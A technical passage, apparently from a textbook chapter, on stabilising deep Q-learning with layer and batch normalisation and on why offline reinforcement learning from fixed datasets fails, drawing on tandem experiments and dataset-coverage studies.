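Changing the target limits how errors enter a backup, but the network still determines how much updating one estimate changes the others. Many practitioners therefore also change the network, usually by normalising the outputs of its hidden layers. Some use the extra stability to train far more on each transition, and others use it to drop the replay buffer.

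### Why layer normalisation limits extrapolation

Most Q-networks use ReLU units, so their output continues in a straight line far from the training data. If the estimate rises with motor torque across the recorded range, it keeps rising beyond that range, and the actor moves towards the largest torque. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this extrapolation on a toy problem in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. They fitted a small network to points in a circle of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the output grew without limit unless the network used layer normalisation.

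Layer normalisation takes the $k$ outputs of a layer for one input, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. In the form that Gallici and colleagues use,

$$\text{LN}_i(f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{f_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a layer outputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 2.24, and the normalised outputs are about −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67. Their squares add up to 1. An extreme action that made every output a thousand times larger would give the same four numbers.

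The normalised vector $\psi(s,a)$ never has a length above 1, and a ReLU can only shorten it. If $w$ denotes the weights of the last layer, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \text{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|$$

for every state and action, including those absent from the data. (Common implementations leave out the $1/\sqrt{k}$, which makes the limit larger but still independent of the input.) The bound applies to one set of weights at a time. Training can still increase $w$, so this argument alone does not rule out divergence.

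Ball and colleagues tested layer normalisation on SAC agents that drew half of each batch from recorded data and half from their own experience. It stopped the critic's values from diverging on complex tasks. They preferred it to methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because it still let the agent try unfamiliar actions and learn from the results.

### Predicting divergence from the network's kernel

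Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, studied the same problem with a fixed dataset, where the agent cannot try the actions it overrates. Like Achiam and colleagues, they measure the spillover between estimates with the neural tangent kernel. Let $X$ be the pairs in the dataset and $X^*$ the next states paired with the actions the current policy would choose there. With small steps, each round of training multiplies the vector of TD errors by $I + \eta A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and

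$$A = \gamma\, G(X^*, X) - G(X, X)$$

The matrix $G(X,X)$ describes how updates change the estimates themselves, and $G(X^*,X)$ describes how they change the estimates inside the targets. The errors grow if some eigenvalue of $A$ has a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. For the two-state example with data only from $s_1$, $A$ is the single number $2\gamma - 1$, the growth rate found earlier.

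SEEM also predicted when training would break down. The weight in the two-state example grows exponentially, but in a two-layer network the gradients grow along with the weights, so the values reach infinity after a finite number of steps. The theory implies that the inverse of the TD error falls linearly. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and found that it would reach zero at step 605. When they continued training, the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers at that step. With the Adam optimiser, which most deep learning uses, the theory predicts slower growth, and the values of a three-layer network rose roughly with the cube of the step count.

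Normalisation changes the kernel, which describes how an update at one input affects the estimates at others. In a plain two-layer network with two inputs, an update at (0.1, 0.2) moved the estimate at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as far as the estimate at the updated point. With layer normalisation, the effect was largest at the updated point and faded with distance. In a simulated walking task, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the values stable, whereas weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training) made little difference.

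Normalisation helped most when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot experience on which an expert scores 100 per task. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions the data do not support, scored about 50 points in total over the nine tasks. Adding layer normalisation raised the total to 300, still only about 33 per task. On the full datasets, normalisation made little difference.

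The analysis leaves out target networks and assumes that the kernel's direction and the policy's preferred actions settle during training. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in their offline experiments but could not explain it, and they say the analysis does not extend to online learning, where new transitions keep changing the kernel. Layer normalisation still helped online. On two simulated robots, SAC without a target network scored near zero, but with layer normalisation it did as well as ordinary SAC.

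### A convergence proof without a target network

Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalisation with $\ell^2$ regularisation, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, makes off-policy TD learning converge. They showed that this combination makes the off-policy term of their stability criterion negative and the nonlinear term negligible.

For the off-policy term, consider only the last layer's weights, and let $b$ be the rate at which the current estimate changes as the weights move in a direction $v$, and $a$ the rate for the next estimate. The term is the average of $\gamma ab - b^2$, and

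$$\gamma ab - b^2 = \left(\tfrac{\gamma a}{2}\right)^2 - \left(b - \tfrac{\gamma a}{2}\right)^2 \le \left(\tfrac{\gamma a}{2}\right)^2$$

Without normalisation, $a$ can be arbitrarily large because nothing limits the features of next states that the data rarely cover. With normalisation and an activation function whose slope is at most 1, $a$ cannot exceed the length of $v$. The term is then at most $(\gamma/2)^2\|v\|^2$, or $0.245\|v\|^2$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, whatever policy produced the data. Subtracting slightly more than $0.245w$ in each update direction makes the term negative. The contribution from the earlier layer shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ and the nonlinear term in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so both are negligible in a wide enough network.

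The proof needs several conditions:

- The layer must be wider than some finite threshold, but the theorem does not give its value.
- The activation functions must be smooth, which excludes ReLU.
- The weights must stay within a bounded region.
- The step sizes must shrink over time, as in the tabular theorem.
- The data must come from a fixed distribution, and the target policy must not change. Both change during Q-learning.

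Learning is also guaranteed only to reach a fixed point of the regularised update, which need not be the true Q-function. Strong regularisation pulls this fixed point towards zero, so Gallici and colleagues advise adding the $\ell^2$ penalty only where layer normalisation alone fails, and at first only to the last layer.

Combining layer normalisation with an $\ell^2$ penalty stopped the divergence on Baird's counterexample. Layer normalisation accounted for most of the effect. The $\ell^2$ penalty made little difference on its own, and the combination needed only a small penalty. In all the other experiments, layer normalisation was enough by itself.

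### PQN: Q-learning on fresh data

PQN (parallelised Q-network) is the algorithm that Gallici and colleagues built on this result. It has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. Many copies of the environment run at once on the graphics processor (GPU), each taking ε-greedy actions for a short stretch. The algorithm then computes targets backward from the end of the stretch:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')\right]$$

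It trains on the stretch in small batches and discards it. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary one-step target, and larger values give observed rewards more weight. The best value on Atari was 0.65, which bootstraps after about three steps on average and clearly beat one-step targets.

On ten Atari games chosen to represent the whole suite, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in about one hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO. It also beat Double DQN in the same number of frames, using 780,000 gradient steps where Double DQN used 12.5 million. After another 100 million frames, which took half an hour, it matched the median score of Rainbow, which takes around three days per game.

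PQN is therefore claimed to be up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN methods. That comparison is with a pipeline that runs one game on a CPU and trains the network on a GPU, so much of the gain comes from running many copies of the game on the GPU. PQN was about 6 times faster than replay-based methods that already ran entirely on the GPU.

PQN gives up most of the data reuse that off-policy learning allows. It still learns off-policy from its own ε-greedy actions, but it can't learn from demonstrations, old logs or a rare success it saw a million steps ago. When Gallici and colleagues added a buffer of a million transitions, the final score did not change and training took about 6 times as long. This is good evidence that replay is unnecessary when fresh Atari frames are very easy to generate, but little evidence about physical robots. PQN also stayed below the human score in 17 of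 57 games, mainly those that are hard to explore, and Rainbow remained slightly more sample-efficient.

### Why more training on each transition fails

When data are hard to collect, the natural step is instead to raise the update-to-data ratio, the number of gradient steps per environment step. SAC normally takes one. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) raised this to 20 on simulated robots, and SAC did poorly on the two hardest, Ant and Humanoid. The error in its value estimates fluctuated during training and differed widely between state-action pairs, and this unevenness can change which action looks best.

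Their algorithm, REDQ, trains ten Q-networks on a shared target. Each update uses the lower estimate from two networks picked at random, while the actor maximises the average of all ten. Chen and colleagues proved for the tabular case that the average bias of the target depends only on how many networks enter the minimum. Adding networks to the ensemble reduces the noise in the average. Taking the minimum over all ten would be far too pessimistic. If each estimate of an action has an independent standard normal error, the lowest of ten is 1.54 too low on average and the lowest of two is 0.56 too low.

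At a ratio of 20, REDQ learned much faster than SAC on four simulated robots. Halfway through training, it scored 1.4 times as much as MBPO, a leading method that learns a model of the environment, and at the end it scored 1.1 times as much. MBPO also took about 75% longer to run than REDQ. But REDQ makes 200 critic updates per environment step where SAC makes two, and *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a smaller ensemble to reduce this computation.

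### Resets and feature normalisation

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attributed the failure at high replay ratios to overfitting to early experience. They let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions, trained it on them 100,000 times and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. In another experiment, an agent with nine updates per step learned badly, but a newly initialised agent that started with the first agent's replay buffer learned quickly. The data were therefore adequate, but the first agent's network could not make use of them.

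Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network periodically while keeping the buffer. With a complete reset every 200,000 steps, SAC's interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the runs) on a set of simulated control tasks rose from 501 to 656. For DrQ, a version of SAC that learns from images, resetting the last three layers raised the score from 569 to 762. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for DrQ. Performance drops after each reset, which would be awkward on a machine already in use, but it usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, so the method suits only agents that can store their experience.

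Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment with 1,000 transitions and an easier task, and attributed the problem to diverging value estimates rather than overfitting. The agent could recover, but it took longer the more it had trained on the initial data. During that training its value estimates grew enormously, even for state-action pairs in the data, where an overfitted network would have been accurate. At 32 updates per step, ordinary runs on a humanoid task diverged in the same way, and did so at any point in training, not only at the beginning.

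Hussing and colleagues traced the growth to actions missing from the data. When they penalised the actor for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer, the values still diverged, but much less. They suspect that Adam worsens the divergence, because its running averages of past gradients keep pushing the values up after one bad target.

Their fix divides the output of the critic's last hidden layer by its length, so the feature vector has length 1 and only the final weights can set the scale of the values. This is similar to layer normalisation but stricter, and it takes one line of code. On 15 control tasks, agents with normalised features and 8 updates per step matched the mean score of agents with resets and 32 updates per step. On simulated dogs, which are especially hard to control, SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour. Agents with normalised features learned well there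 with a single update per step, and with 8 updates and resets they matched TD-MPC2, a strong model-based method.

Divergence doesn't fully explain the problems with heavier data reuse. The normalised agents performed slightly worse with 32 updates than with 8, and resetting the actor restored much of the lost performance. On one hopping task, resets beat feature normalisation until Hussing and colleagues removed the second critic, which suggests that taking the minimum of two critics had been too pessimistic there. In some other tasks, using a single critic made learning unstable.

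Heavy reuse can also distort the weights. In their 2026 analysis of the reward-triggered loop, Chen and colleagues found that a few weights grow disproportionately while most barely change, and the network becomes less able to adapt. They track this with a "spike ratio", which measures how concentrated the extreme weights are in each layer.

### Batch normalisation and the choice of statistics

Batch normalisation also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes them for each unit across all the inputs in a batch. The estimate for one transition then depends on which others are in the batch. In supervised learning, the network uses these batch statistics during training (training mode) and a running average of them afterwards (evaluation mode). A Q-learner trains and uses its network at the same time, so the designer has to choose a mode for every use.

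Batch normalisation causes a further problem in actor-critic methods. The actions in the current pairs come from the replay buffer, while the next actions in the targets come from the current actor, so the network normalises the two groups with different statistics if they pass through the critic separately. CrossQ, which Aditya Bhatt and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes both groups through the critic in one batch. It also removes the target network, uses wider critics and blends batch statistics with running ones. It learned from less data than earlier methods, which contradicted a common view that batch normalisation does not work in deep reinforcement learning.

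Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested the modes one at a time on robot control from images. The step that trains the actor needed evaluation mode, because in training mode the critic's estimates became inaccurate and learning collapsed. Larger batches didn't help, so noisy statistics weren't the cause. Adding one buffer action to the batch for every two actor actions did help, which suggests the cause was the mismatch between buffer and actor actions. For the target, batch statistics were better on two tasks and running statistics on one. Running statistics failed outright when they were not updated in the target network.

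DQN-style networks take only the state as input, so they don't have this mismatch between actions, but batch normalisation had done badly there too, including in PQN. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the statistics used for normalisation. The experiments used C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, on 26 Atari games. Using running statistics in the target computation cut the average score over training to 48% of plain C51's, while using statistics from the current batch of next states raised it to 154%. Running statistics describe older networks and older data, and both keep changing in Q-learning.

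The corrected version also tolerated heavy data reuse. Plain C51 improved up to 2 updates per environment step, levelled off, and got worse beyond 4. With batch normalisation and a rule that resets the length of the weights after each update, C51 reached 11.5 times the reference score at 8 updates per step and stayed at that level with 12 updates. The reference was plain C51 with 0.25 updates per step, trained for only 5 million frames, a fortieth of the usual amount on Atari, so its score was low. The best version also used a decaying learning rate, which plain C51 did not.

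With batch normalisation, using batch statistics for both acting and bootstrapping, PQN reached a final score of 4.59 times the human level after 400 million frames, compared with 4.14 with layer normalisation. With a different loss function, both reached about 4.67. Batch normalisation is a workable alternative here, but it has more settings to get wrong, and an agent that acts in a single environment has no batch to compute statistics from.

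### Off-policy learning in parallel simulation

PPO has long been the standard choice for GPU simulators, which can run thousands of robots at once. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) traces the first attempts to compete with it using off-policy methods. Parallel Q-Learning scaled up DDPG in 2023, but its developers did not test it on a physical robot. In 2025, FastTD3 trained policies that worked on real humanoids. The same year, Antonin Raffin made SAC stable in these simulators through extensive tuning.

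Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, reduced the number of updates instead of raising it. Their agent collects data from 1,024 environments, stores up to 10 million transitions, and takes two gradient steps, each on a batch of 2,048, for every 1,024 new transitions. The average transition is therefore used about four times, compared with 32 in the 2013 DQN. The networks have 2.5 million weights, whereas earlier fast methods such as FastTD3 used around 0.2 million. Larger critics tend to be less stable, so Kim and colleagues combined several of the remedies above:

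- batch normalisation, with current and next pairs in one batch as in CrossQ
- a normalisation of the final features, similar in purpose to Hussing and colleagues' method
- rescaling of each weight vector to length 1 after every update
- a critic that predicts a distribution over a fixed range, with rewards scaled to fit it

Adding these parts one by one to a plain critic kept the sizes of the weights, features and gradients under control. Weight rescaling alone gave only modest gains.

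The comparison with PPO depends on the robot. On 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, which have few joints, FlashSAC was only slightly better. On 10 tasks with dexterous hands and humanoids it learned faster and reached higher scores, although PPO had four times as many environment steps and about three times the computing time. The largest gaps were in training a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to walk in the real world:

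| Task on the physical G1 | FlashSAC | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking on flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Climbing 15 cm stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |

Kim and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards and techniques for transfer from simulation, but some of the difference could still come from software. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *WarpSAC* that a widely used PPO implementation lacks the faster arithmetic and compilation that the new off-policy methods use, and they added both to their own PPO baseline.

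Standard off-policy methods don't show the same advantage. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO with 2,048 parallel environments often reached high scores sooner than SAC and TD-MPC2 with their default settings. *QTOP* (November 2026) still describes PPO as the most common choice for most tasks in parallel simulation, and says that off-policy methods scale poorly without modification. The FlashSAC results are therefore a reason to consider a redesigned off-policy method for a robot with many joints, but they don't suggest that an ordinary SAC implementation would train faster than PPO.

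Wu and colleagues also question how many of FlashSAC's stabilisers are necessary. They found that weight rescaling helped on most of the slower benchmarks with little data, but often hurt in parallel simulation, especially in small networks. In parallel simulation, the buffer already covers most of what the critic must evaluate, and rescaling stops the critic from fitting the values closely. WarpSAC's version for plentiful data drops the rescaling and the second critic, and samples recent transitions more often than old ones. It keeps the rest of FlashSAC's architecture, so the result is not evidence against normalisation in general.

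On the flat-ground G1 task, WarpSAC trained in about 35 minutes, compared with 55 for FlashSAC on the same hardware. In a simulated task where the G1 carries a box, the success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.4%. Removing the second critic was less reliable. It worked best on object manipulation, but on rough terrain it gave less consistent results than keeping both critics.

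## Why learning from a fixed dataset fails

FlashSAC and WarpSAC reuse old data, but they also collect new data throughout training, so the agent soon finds out when it has overrated an action. An offline agent lacks this check because it trains on a fixed dataset, such as a robot's logs or a hospital's records, and does not act until training is over. A standard deep Q-learner trained this way can end up far worse than the policy that produced its data, even though Q-learning seems well suited to offline training because its targets don't depend on who chose the actions.

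### One action that nobody tried

Suppose a dataset contains a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with a reward of 0. In $s'$ the data contain only action $a$, which pays 1 and ends the episode. Nobody tried action $b$ there, which in fact pays 0 and also ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error develops in four steps:

1. The target for the move into $s'$ is $0 + 0.99 \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so it needs a value for $b$ as well as for $a$.
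2. No recorded transition corrects the estimate for $b$. A table returns whatever number the entry started with, say 5. A network returns a guess that depends on its updates for other states and actions.
3. The maximum compares 1 with 5 and selects the 5.
4. The target becomes $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$, although the data support only 0.99. The learner stores 4.95 for the move from $s$ and then passes it back to earlier states.

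Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The error shrinks slowly with distance from $s'$. A state 100 moves before $s'$ still gets a value of 1.83, so the learner would turn down an immediate reward of 1 there, walk to $s'$, choose $b$ and receive nothing.

More training doesn't help. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of an artificial environment built from the data, much like Watkins and Dayan's deck of cards. In this environment, each unrecorded action ends the episode and pays that action's initial value estimate. There, $b$ pays 5, so 4.95 is the correct value.

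A guess that is too low does much less damage. If the entry for $b$ had started at −5, the maximum would have picked $a$ and the value of $s$ would have been right. At worst, the learner would miss a good action that nobody had tried. In a table, the simple fix is to start every entry at or below the lowest possible return. This doesn't work for a network, because training on $b$ in other states also changes the estimate for $b$ in $s'$, and one overestimate can be enough to make the maximum or the actor pick the wrong action.

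Actions that do appear in the data can have wrong values too. If an action gives a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains a single try that happened to give 100, Q-learning values the action at 100 instead of 1. The network also fits common transitions more closely than rare ones, so it may be inaccurate for the states and actions the new policy would reach, even when the dataset includes them.

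### How acting corrects the guess

An agent that can act corrects the error by choosing $b$, because of the estimate of 5, and getting 0. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate falls to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625. After three tries $a$ looks better, and the value of $s$ drifts back towards 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful during online training, because they lead the agent to try the actions it knows least about. If an action's value is underestimated, correcting it takes deliberate exploration, because a greedy agent never tries that action.

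Ordinary deep Q-learning is off-policy, but it still relies on this correction. Its replay buffer mostly holds the agent's own recent behaviour with a little noise added, so the data stay close to the current policy. With a fixed dataset, the policy moves away from the data, and the agent cannot collect new data to correct this.

The problem persists in newer algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the offline form of overestimation bias, made worse because the selected action may lie outside the dataset. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of steering a flow policy towards actions with high Q-values. A flow policy turns random noise into an action in small steps. One method found the actions with the highest Q-values, but these were also the farthest from the dataset and did not perform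 well.

### Three tests on a simulated robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with DDPG on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, running each test five times. In each test, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second, newly initialised agent learned from that data without acting.

| Test | Where the data came from | What happened to the second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
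| Final buffer | All 1 million transitions from the first agent's training, with heavy exploration noise (scale 0.5) | Value estimates were highly unstable and returns suffered |
| Concurrent | The first agent's buffer as it filled, with ordinary noise (scale 0.1), while both agents trained from it | Returns were much lower in every trial, and value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable |
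| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a trained expert | Value estimates diverged quickly and the agent failed to learn |

The second agent did poorly in the imitation experiment, even though its data were the best of the three. It soon preferred actions that the expert never took, and the dataset had no examples of those actions to correct its estimates. The final buffer was meant to avoid this problem by including a wide range of states and actions, but the second agent still did poorly with it.

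The concurrent test is the most surprising because the usual explanations for failure don't apply. The data were good enough to learn from, since the first agent was learning from them at the same time with the same algorithm. The two agents differed in their starting weights and in which of them chose the actions. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action, and the disappointing result went into the buffer, where it could correct the estimate. When the second agent overrated a different action, it could not try it, so the buffer gained no result to correct the error unless the first agent happened to make the same mistake.

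These tests used only DDPG, a rather fragile algorithm with one critic and no mechanism to limit overestimation. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the failure is due to the data and how much to DDPG.

### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more controlled version of the concurrent test. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on Atari, an arrangement they called a tandem. The "active" agent played and learned as usual. The "passive" agent had the same design but different starting weights, and it learned from exactly the same batches in the same order. It played only to have its score measured.

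The passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent across 57 Atari games and several smaller environments. After 100 million frames, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but much less similar for other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the error grew with training.

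Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, mostly on four games (*Breakout*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*):

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
| --- | --- |
| Train it on the active agent's own targets | Overestimation disappeared, but the gap in scores shrank only a little |
| More random actions by the active agent | Clearly closer to the active agent's score |
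| Random repeats of the last action by the game ("sticky actions") | No substantial change |
| Let it sample from 2 or 4 million past transitions instead of 1 million | Slower decline, but it still fell well behind |
| More updates on the same data | Worse |
| The Adam optimiser for both agents | Both improved, and the gap stayed |
| Share the first four of the network's five layers with the active agent | Matched the active agent |
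| Take 10–20% of its data from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| Take 50% of its data from its own play | No gap |

Random actions and sticky actions both add randomness, but only the agent's own random actions add rarely tried actions to the data. On CartPole, a small balancing task, wider networks also had smaller gaps and deeper networks had larger ones.

In a second design, the "forked" tandem, the researchers trained an agent normally, copied its weights to a passive agent, and froze the original, which kept playing to supply data. The passive agent therefore began as a strong player and learned from data generated by its own starting policy, but in all but the easiest games its score soon collapsed. The collapse was slower when they froze the replay buffer instead, so that the data came from several past policies. The agent couldn't keep a skill it already had, so the difficulty isn't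 only in learning to play from someone else's data.

### Bootstrapping or over-generalisation?

Ostrovski and colleagues argue that learning from a fixed dataset fails mainly because a flexible network trained on data with too little variety gives wrong values to rare actions. In their view, bootstrapping amplifies these errors but isn't needed to produce them. The deadly triad account instead attributes instability to a loop in which updates raise their own targets.

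Ostrovski and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from the forked tandem. They replaced Q-learning with SARSA, and then with plain regression on the complete observed returns, which involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum in the target. They report that the regression's error on the observed returns became small, but the agent's score collapsed as badly as before. A newly initialised network trained the same way never played better than chance. The network had learned accurate values for the actions that the frozen policy usually took and poor ones for the rest. Some of the poor values were too high, so the agent chose those actions when it picked the highest-valued one.

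The test with shared targets supports the same conclusion. The passive agent learned from the same target values as the active agent, yet it still failed in all but the easiest games. The result with shared layers is also hard to reconcile with the triad account. Baird's counterexample shows that linear learning can diverge too, but the passive agent was better behaved when it shared four of five layers and trained only a linear output layer.

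An example in Fujimoto and colleagues' appendix shows how accurate values for the recorded actions can still produce a bad policy. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_1$, where action $a_0$ gives 0 and leads back to $s_0$. All other rewards are 0, and the dataset contains only these two moves. The learner is a kernel method, which values an action by averaging the recorded uses of that action in nearby states. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it correctly values $a_1$ in $s_0$ at 50.25 and $a_0$ in $s_1$ at 49.75. But with one example of each action, it assigns those same values in every state. It therefore chooses $a_1$ everywhere and gets stuck in $s_1$, where it receives no reward, even though none of its estimates diverge.

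Other evidence does link failure to diverging value estimates. In the Hopper tests, the estimates blew up. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that on Atari too, falling scores tended to coincide with diverging values, and that the best algorithms had stable values. Yue and colleagues could use a matrix that describes bootstrapping to predict the step at which an offline run would break down. *A Tutorial* (2025), on offline learning theory, notes that errors in a bootstrapped target can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

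Bootstrapping mostly explains why values diverge, while over-generalisation mostly explains why an agent with plausible values can still play badly. The regression experiment shows that agents can fail without bootstrapping, but it doesn't show that bootstrapping is harmless, especially for DDPG, whose actor could search a continuous range of actions, whereas the Atari agents had at most 18 to overrate. The largest $|Q|$ in the log can help diagnose a failing offline run. If it is outside the range of possible values, changes to the target or normalisation may help. If it is inside that range and the score is still poor, those changes will probably do little, because the network's ranking of rare actions is wrong.

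A third problem arises only when the trained agent acts. A small mistake can take it to a state that the data don't contain, where its next action is likely to be worse. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action, including the rare ones. This closed most of the performance gap between the two, but some of it remained in some games. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) likewise concluded that poor generalisation by the policy is one of the largest and most neglected limits on offline learning.

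Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, they repeated the tandem comparison on 31 tasks, and the offline agents again performed worse than the online ones. In one test, they gave the offline agent an exact copy of the online agent's model at every training step. The performance gap nearly vanished on one hopping task but remained large on a task with a four-legged robot.

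### When a fixed dataset is enough

A fixed dataset can also work very well. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded everything that a DQN agent experienced during its training on 60 Atari games, which came to 50 million transitions per game. They then trained new agents on these recordings alone, without restricting which actions the agents could consider. On their scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the fully trained online DQN:

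| Offline agent | Median score | Games won against the online DQN (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. REM (random ensemble mixture), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, is simpler. Its network has many outputs for each action, $Q_1$ to $Q_K$, with $K = 200$ in their experiments. For each update, the algorithm draws random non-negative weights that add up to 1 and trains the weighted mixture:

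$$\sum_k \alpha_k Q_k(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_k \alpha_k Q_k(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The mixture weights change with every update, so the network has to satisfy the Bellman equation for every mixture of its outputs, and one output that happens to be accurate isn't enough. When the agent acts, it uses the plain average of the outputs.

Part of the gain over the online DQN comes from the optimiser, since the online agent used the original one. When the offline DQN used that optimiser too, it fell short of the online agent. Still, 83% is far from the collapse in the tandem experiments, and the offline agents with better algorithms clearly beat the agent that collected their data.

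The difference comes largely from coverage, which is how well the data represent the actions the learned policy will choose and the states it will reach. The recordings came from every stage of a DQN's training, from random play to its final skill, so they included the consequences of many mistakes. A tandem agent, by contrast, sampled from only the latest million transitions. Ostrovski and colleagues suggested this explanation, and the slower decline with larger buffers fits it.

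Sheer quantity doesn't explain the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that a random 10% of the recordings was enough to roughly match the online DQN on most of the games they tested, while 1% was not. Ten per cent is 5 million transitions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used twice as many, but all 10 million came from a single, partly trained DQN. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly on them, and even QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally scored below the noisy policy that had produced the data. That policy took a random action one time in five in most episodes, so some randomness around one way of playing isn't a substitute for many different ways of playing. (The experiments also differed in other respects, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

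The choice of algorithm also matters. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the final-buffer test on simulated robots and found that TD3 did well offline where DDPG failed. Better algorithms can therefore work with somewhat worse coverage. Fitted Q-iteration, the simplest offline method, repeatedly fits a regression to the Bellman targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly reports that this method works with good coverage and gets worse as the gaps in the data grow.

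Small problems are much easier to cover with a fixed dataset. In Fujimoto and colleagues' appendix, DDPG learned to swing up a pendulum and to move a two-joint arm from only 5,000 steps of completely random behaviour. Random actions cover nearly all of a task that small, but in Hopper a random policy falls over long before it reaches most of the states that matter.

Wide coverage and data from other agents usually come together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) separated them with a modified tandem on 55 Atari games. The passive agent played 10% of the episodes and both agents learned from the same buffer, so their data had identical coverage and differed only in the share each agent had produced. The passive agent still did significantly worse. Lin and colleagues also trained ensembles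 of ten agents that shared their data. Each member produced a tenth of the data, like the passive agent, and most members did worse than a single agent trained alone. But they did better than the passive agent, probably because ten different players cover more of the game than one dominant player. Sharing data among many explorers thus makes each one learn less well, which can cancel some of the benefit of the wider exploration.

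Chen and colleagues' DreamerV3 experiments suggest that a useful dataset might combine exploratory and task-relevant data. Agents trained only on the later, more expert half of the online agent's data did worse than agents trained on all of it. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake helped offline agents avoid unfamiliar states. But purely exploratory data led to much lower scores on two hard tasks, making a quadruped run and using a robot arm to pick up and place objects, because much of the data was irrelevant to the task. On the quadruped task, rewarding the data-collecting agent for both the task and novelty could produce better data than rewarding it for the task alone.

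Adding a little of the learner's own experience also worked. When the offline agent collected 10% of its data itself, it generally caught up with the online agent. A version that collected data only when its model's predictions became unusually poor needed to collect 5.67% on average. Lin and colleagues' passive agent also had 10% of its own data but did not catch up, so the right amount depends on the method and the task.

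Coverage is hard to check in advance because the data need to overlap with what the learned policy will do, and that policy doesn't exist until training has finished. In the forked tandem, the data matched the starting policy perfectly, but after a few updates they no longer matched the policy being trained. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset if training continues indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues' runs were finite, so their results don't refute this, but they show that a varied enough dataset can support a full training run. Few logs from hospitals, factories or robots are that varied, because they rarely include all the mistakes of someone learning the task from scratch. The alternative is to change the algorithm so that the learned policy stays close to the actions in the data.

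## Restricting updates to actions in the data: batch-constrained Q-learning and its successors

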